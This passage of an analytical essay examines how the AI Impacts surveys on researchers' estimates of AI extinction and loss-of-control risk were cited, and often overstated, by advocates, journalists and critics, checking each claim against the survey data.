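Weiss-Blatt compared AI Impacts' work on AI safety to research on vaccine safety by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the anti-vaccine activist. A strong prior belief is a reason to check someone's work, as the comparison implies. But a study of vaccine safety tries to establish whether vaccines do harm, while ESPAI records what other people think, and Grace's own opinion of AI doesn't enter the median. It would be closer to compare ESPAI to a poll in which Kennedy questioned thousands of vaccine scientists and published the questions and answers. Readers would check his wording carefully, but they couldn't dismiss the scientists' answers just because he had asked the questions. Weiss-Blatt's comparison also assumes that fear of AI is as unfounded as fear of vaccines, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

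Grace told Scientific American that the charge of belonging to effective altruism is "probably hard to head off". She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that beliefs at AI Impacts vary more than people think.

### Peer review

Weiss-Blatt wrote in April 2023 that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. Grace replied that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey, and that reviewers had therefore in effect approved the method. That is true of the general outcome question, but the earlier review didn't cover the two questions Weiss-Blatt was criticising, on extinction and loss of control, because AI Impacts added them in 2022.

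The same journal published the 2022 and 2023 results in October 2025, which disproves the suggestion that the work was too poor to pass review. The paper also partly answers Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the survey lacked serious statistical analysis, since it includes significance tests, rules for excluding answers and the comparison with non-respondents. Most of that analysis concerns 2023, however, and the journal did not judge the smaller 2022 survey by itself. Reviewers also could not tell whether 5% is the right number. Grace and colleagues say in the paper that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", and they list the framing effects among the reasons.

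## How advocates and the press used the figures

AI Impacts worded its own summary of the 2022 results carefully, giving both the 5% median for an "extremely bad" outcome and the 48% of respondents who put its chance at 10% or more. The loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10%, came further down the page. The best-known version of the "half of AI researchers" claim probably comes from that question, because the claim mentions an inability to control AI.

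Harris and Raskin used the figure in *The AI Dilemma*, which they first gave as a talk shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris calls it "a stat that took me by surprise". He says that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction through loss of control, and then repeats it. He asks the audience whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of going down with everyone aboard. He returns to both the figure and the plane near the end. The Center for Humane Technology's video also has the figure in its opening teaser, which accounts for the three mentions Weiss-Blatt counted.

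The figure was the most memorable number in Harris and Raskin's talk, but it fits the talk badly because it is about a danger they had set aside. They told their audience that they had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI becomes smarter than people and ends up killing them. They thought that was a real concern, but their subject was how carelessly companies were releasing chatbots.

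On 24 March, the *New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Harari (Harari et al., 2023). It opened with the same plane analogy and described the people surveyed as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". In April, Harris promoted the video on Twitter with a picture of a crashed plane and a caption that Weiss-Blatt quotes in her Techdirt article.

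Tegmark (2023) published *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* in *Time* on 25 April. He compared AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers think has at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He used the survey figure in two sentences, each with a link to the AI Impacts page, and the technology site Futurism quoted the first.

The wording varied a good deal:

| Version | Who | What |
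|---|---|---|
| *The AI Dilemma* | "50% of AI researchers" | humans "go extinct from our inability to control AI" |
| *New York Times* essay | half of "over 700" people | extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
| NBC interview with Harris and Raskin | "nearly half" of researchers in a survey | an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction" |
| Harris's post | "50%" | "EVERYONE DIES" |
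| Tegmark's article | "half of all AI researchers" | "human extinction" |

NBC's version is the most accurate. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, an EA Forum post, the presenter Lester Holt said "nearly half" and kept the general outcome question's broader description. Raskin then brought up the plane.

### Checking the claim

Half of more than 700 people is over 350, and no question in the 2022 survey got that many answers of 10% or more. The essay's phrase "from future A.I. systems" resembles the wording of the extinction question, which only 149 people answered. Their median answer was 5%, so at most 74 of them, just under half, can have given 10% or more.

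On the loss-of-control question, Weiss-Blatt cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". That is exactly half of the 162 people who answered, and it is probably slightly too low. The median of 162 answers is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd when they are put in order of size. If the median is 10% and anyone answered exactly 10%, both of those answers must be 10%, so at least 82 people gave 10% or more. The number could be higher still, because 10% is a very common answer.

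Weiss-Blatt calls it "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers, and one person more or less hardly affects her point. Since AI Impacts picked the 162 at random from its respondents, the small number is less of a problem than the list of people it surveyed, which held only authors from two conferences. "Half of all AI researchers" therefore goes too far, no matter how many people answered.

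The general outcome question, which her article leaves out, gives the claim broader support. Of the 559 people who answered it, 48%, or about 268, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. That is more than three times Mitchell's 81, and 48% is within the margin of error of half. However, the question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and none of the advocates' versions of the claim mention this condition.

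The advocates described the outcome less carefully. Tegmark and Harris mentioned only extinction, although the loss-of-control question also covers permanent disempowerment and the general outcome question covers anything "extremely bad". Harris's "EVERYONE DIES" is the least accurate of these, because disempowerment includes futures in which people survive. The *Times* essay describes the respondents least accurately, but it is the only version in the table that keeps the disempowerment wording.

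All the versions have the probability about right, though Harris's post shortened "10% or greater" to "a 10% chance". Neither they nor the survey questions give a date, but the images of a plane at the gate and an approaching asteroid suggest that the danger is close. The 2022 respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, 37 years away. Tegmark argued separately that superintelligence was a more short-term issue than climate change, but he couldn't have got that from this survey. Grace and colleagues report that a year later the researchers' combined forecast was 12 years earlier, at 2047, which was much closer to Tegmark's view.

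Weiss-Blatt's verdict in capital letters, "FALSE", is too strong, because nearly half of several hundred published researchers did give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. She is right that the advocates overstated who had answered and what they had predicted. An accurate version, not much less alarming than the slogan, would be that about half of the machine learning authors who answered saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to human extinction or something similarly bad.

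She also holds effective altruist organisations responsible for how the media misrepresented the survey. There is little evidence for this in the case of AI Impacts, because its page, which Tegmark linked to, gave the correct wording and the 48%. However, AI Impacts added the *Times* essay to a list of ten "notable citations" on that page, five of them from the *New York Times*, and did not mention the essay's mistakes there.

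### The plane comparison

The plane comparison would be open to objection even if the numbers were perfect. Giansiracusa (2023), a computer science professor, called it "wildly misleading" the day after the essay appeared, although he agreed with some of the essay's general argument. He wrote that engineers judge a plane's safety from well-understood physics and a large amount of data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". This is a serious problem for the comparison. People would refuse to board because they trust the engineers' 10%, but nobody has shown that AI researchers can estimate the chance of extinction in the same way.

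Sundin (2023), who writes for Warp News, added in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that there was no plane yet, nor even a blueprint for one. He compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. He also complained that the advocates had ignored the hopeful answers, and joked that one could just as well announce a 50% chance of paradise. On the general outcome question, 110 people (20%) gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while only 50 people (9%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance.

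The hopeful answers don't really rebut the plane comparison, though. Harris argued that a 10% chance of killing everyone is too high to accept, and most passengers would agree even if the destination were wonderful. Sundin has a better case when he says that the advocates picked the direct question with the higher median. With the extinction question, the slogan would have been that half of researchers see at least a 5% chance. But the choice probably made little difference to the share giving 10% or more, since that share differed by only four points between the two questions in 2023.

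### The demand for corrections and other replies

Weiss-Blatt asked both the *New York Times* and *Time* for corrections, which she called "the ethical thing to do". *Time* seems to have made none. Its page for Tegmark's article, last modified in August 2026, still has both sentences and no correction note. A copy of the *Times* essay printed on 30 April 2023, a few days after she asked, has no correction either, but the paper could have added one later.

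Her case against the *Times* was stronger. An editor could have found that the claim about 700 people was wrong by checking it against the published data. Tegmark's "half of all AI researchers" is closer to how newspapers ordinarily write "half of Americans" after a poll, although pollsters usually try to sample all Americans and AI Impacts had not tried to sample all AI researchers.

When the journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Harris, she objected that the figure came from one question with about 150 answers, in a survey that had not been peer-reviewed. He replied, "Don't trust one survey", according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), which accuses him of ignoring his own advice because he co-wrote the *Times* essay "weeks later". That order is probably wrong. The Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023), which re-released the interview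 on 2 June, says that Swisher had spoken to Harris "recently". The essay was more than two months old by then, so he probably gave the advice after writing it. It is still an odd defence from someone who had opened and closed a talk with one survey. He may have meant that other evidence pointed the same way, but that doesn't answer Swisher's objection to the number.

The Daily Beast also misreported the survey. It said that 3% of the people contacted, and 20% of respondents, answered the question behind the claim, but those figures are for the extinction question, not the loss-of-control question that Harris was quoting.

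Some people who shared Tegmark's worry about AI also disliked his wording. In an online discussion of his article, one reader called the sentence misleading because the result described only the respondents, who were 17% of the researchers contacted. Someone else agreed that the response rate was worth mentioning, but saw no obvious bias among the respondents and doubted that a higher rate would change the results. The first reader, who had not known what AI Impacts had done to deal with bias, then thought it more likely that the respondents were representative. The reader's remaining complaint was narrower than Weiss-Blatt's, because the reader wanted Tegmark to describe the survey properly but did not dismiss it.

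### The 5% headlines of 2024

When AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, the slogan changed to a 5% chance of human extinction. The group put that number in the headline of its press release, and news outlets used it too. Scientific American described that month's headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The same survey answers can be reported as "a 5% chance" or as "half of researchers see at least a 10% chance", but the first sounds much milder. On the 2023 extinction question, the median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. The new headline was less dramatic, but it presented the median as what "researchers think" even though their answers varied widely.

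Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat, when a majority had given 5% or more. It also reported that nearly 58% agreed that AI could trigger catastrophe. That was the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Anyone who gave 1% also thinks it could happen, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Taken literally, the 58% claim makes researchers look less worried than they were.

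Zeff (2024) wrote in *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* of a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This mixes two survey questions, because the median answer to the one that mentions losing control was 10%. The longer article at Gizmodo did report that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

The *Washington Examiner*'s *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) followed the survey most closely. It kept "or greater" and made clear that the risk depended on machines first becoming smarter than humans. It also quoted Grace, who had told *New Scientist* that a general belief in a risk that isn't tiny was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk", although her own group's headline had put the exact percentage first.

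The paper words this result more carefully than the press release does. Its abstract says that, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "outcomes as bad as human extinction", a phrase that leaves room for outcomes other than extinction. But Grace and colleagues are not consistent. In the results they describe the answers to the direct questions as "greater than 10%", which would leave out everyone who answered exactly 10%. In the discussion they treat all four questions as being about extinction or disempowerment, although the general outcome question doesn't mention disempowerment. Because the answers to the four questions were similar, they infer that most respondents had such outcomes in mind, which is plausible but uncertain.

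Weiss-Blatt could have made these points in January 2024, but her published comments to Scientific American were about effective altruism, not the survey's figures.

### Later uses

Advocates continued to cite the 2022 figure after the newer survey came out. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a page of warnings from AI scientists, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, that begins with it. The page gives the 48% and quotes the description of the outcome from the survey's general question, which makes it more accurate than Harris or Tegmark. But it attributes the result to "738 attendees" of the conferences. Only 559 people answered the question, and AI Impacts had contacted authors rather than attendees, which Weiss-Blatt also got wrong.

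The choice of year is harder to excuse. By the time the book came out, AI Impacts had asked the same question again and received 2,704 answers, nearly five times as many as before, and the share giving at least 10% had fallen to 38%. The site's sentence about the survey does not mention the newer result.

Weiss-Blatt attacked both the book and Harris in her April 2026 review of the documentary *The AI Doc*. She called *The AI Dilemma* "full of misinformation" but did not mention the survey figure again. Instead, she reported that Harris's Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The grant's stated purpose included "messaging cohesion" among people working on existential risk from AI. The grant supports her view that the advocates are allies, but it doesn't show that they coordinated their use of the survey in 2023.
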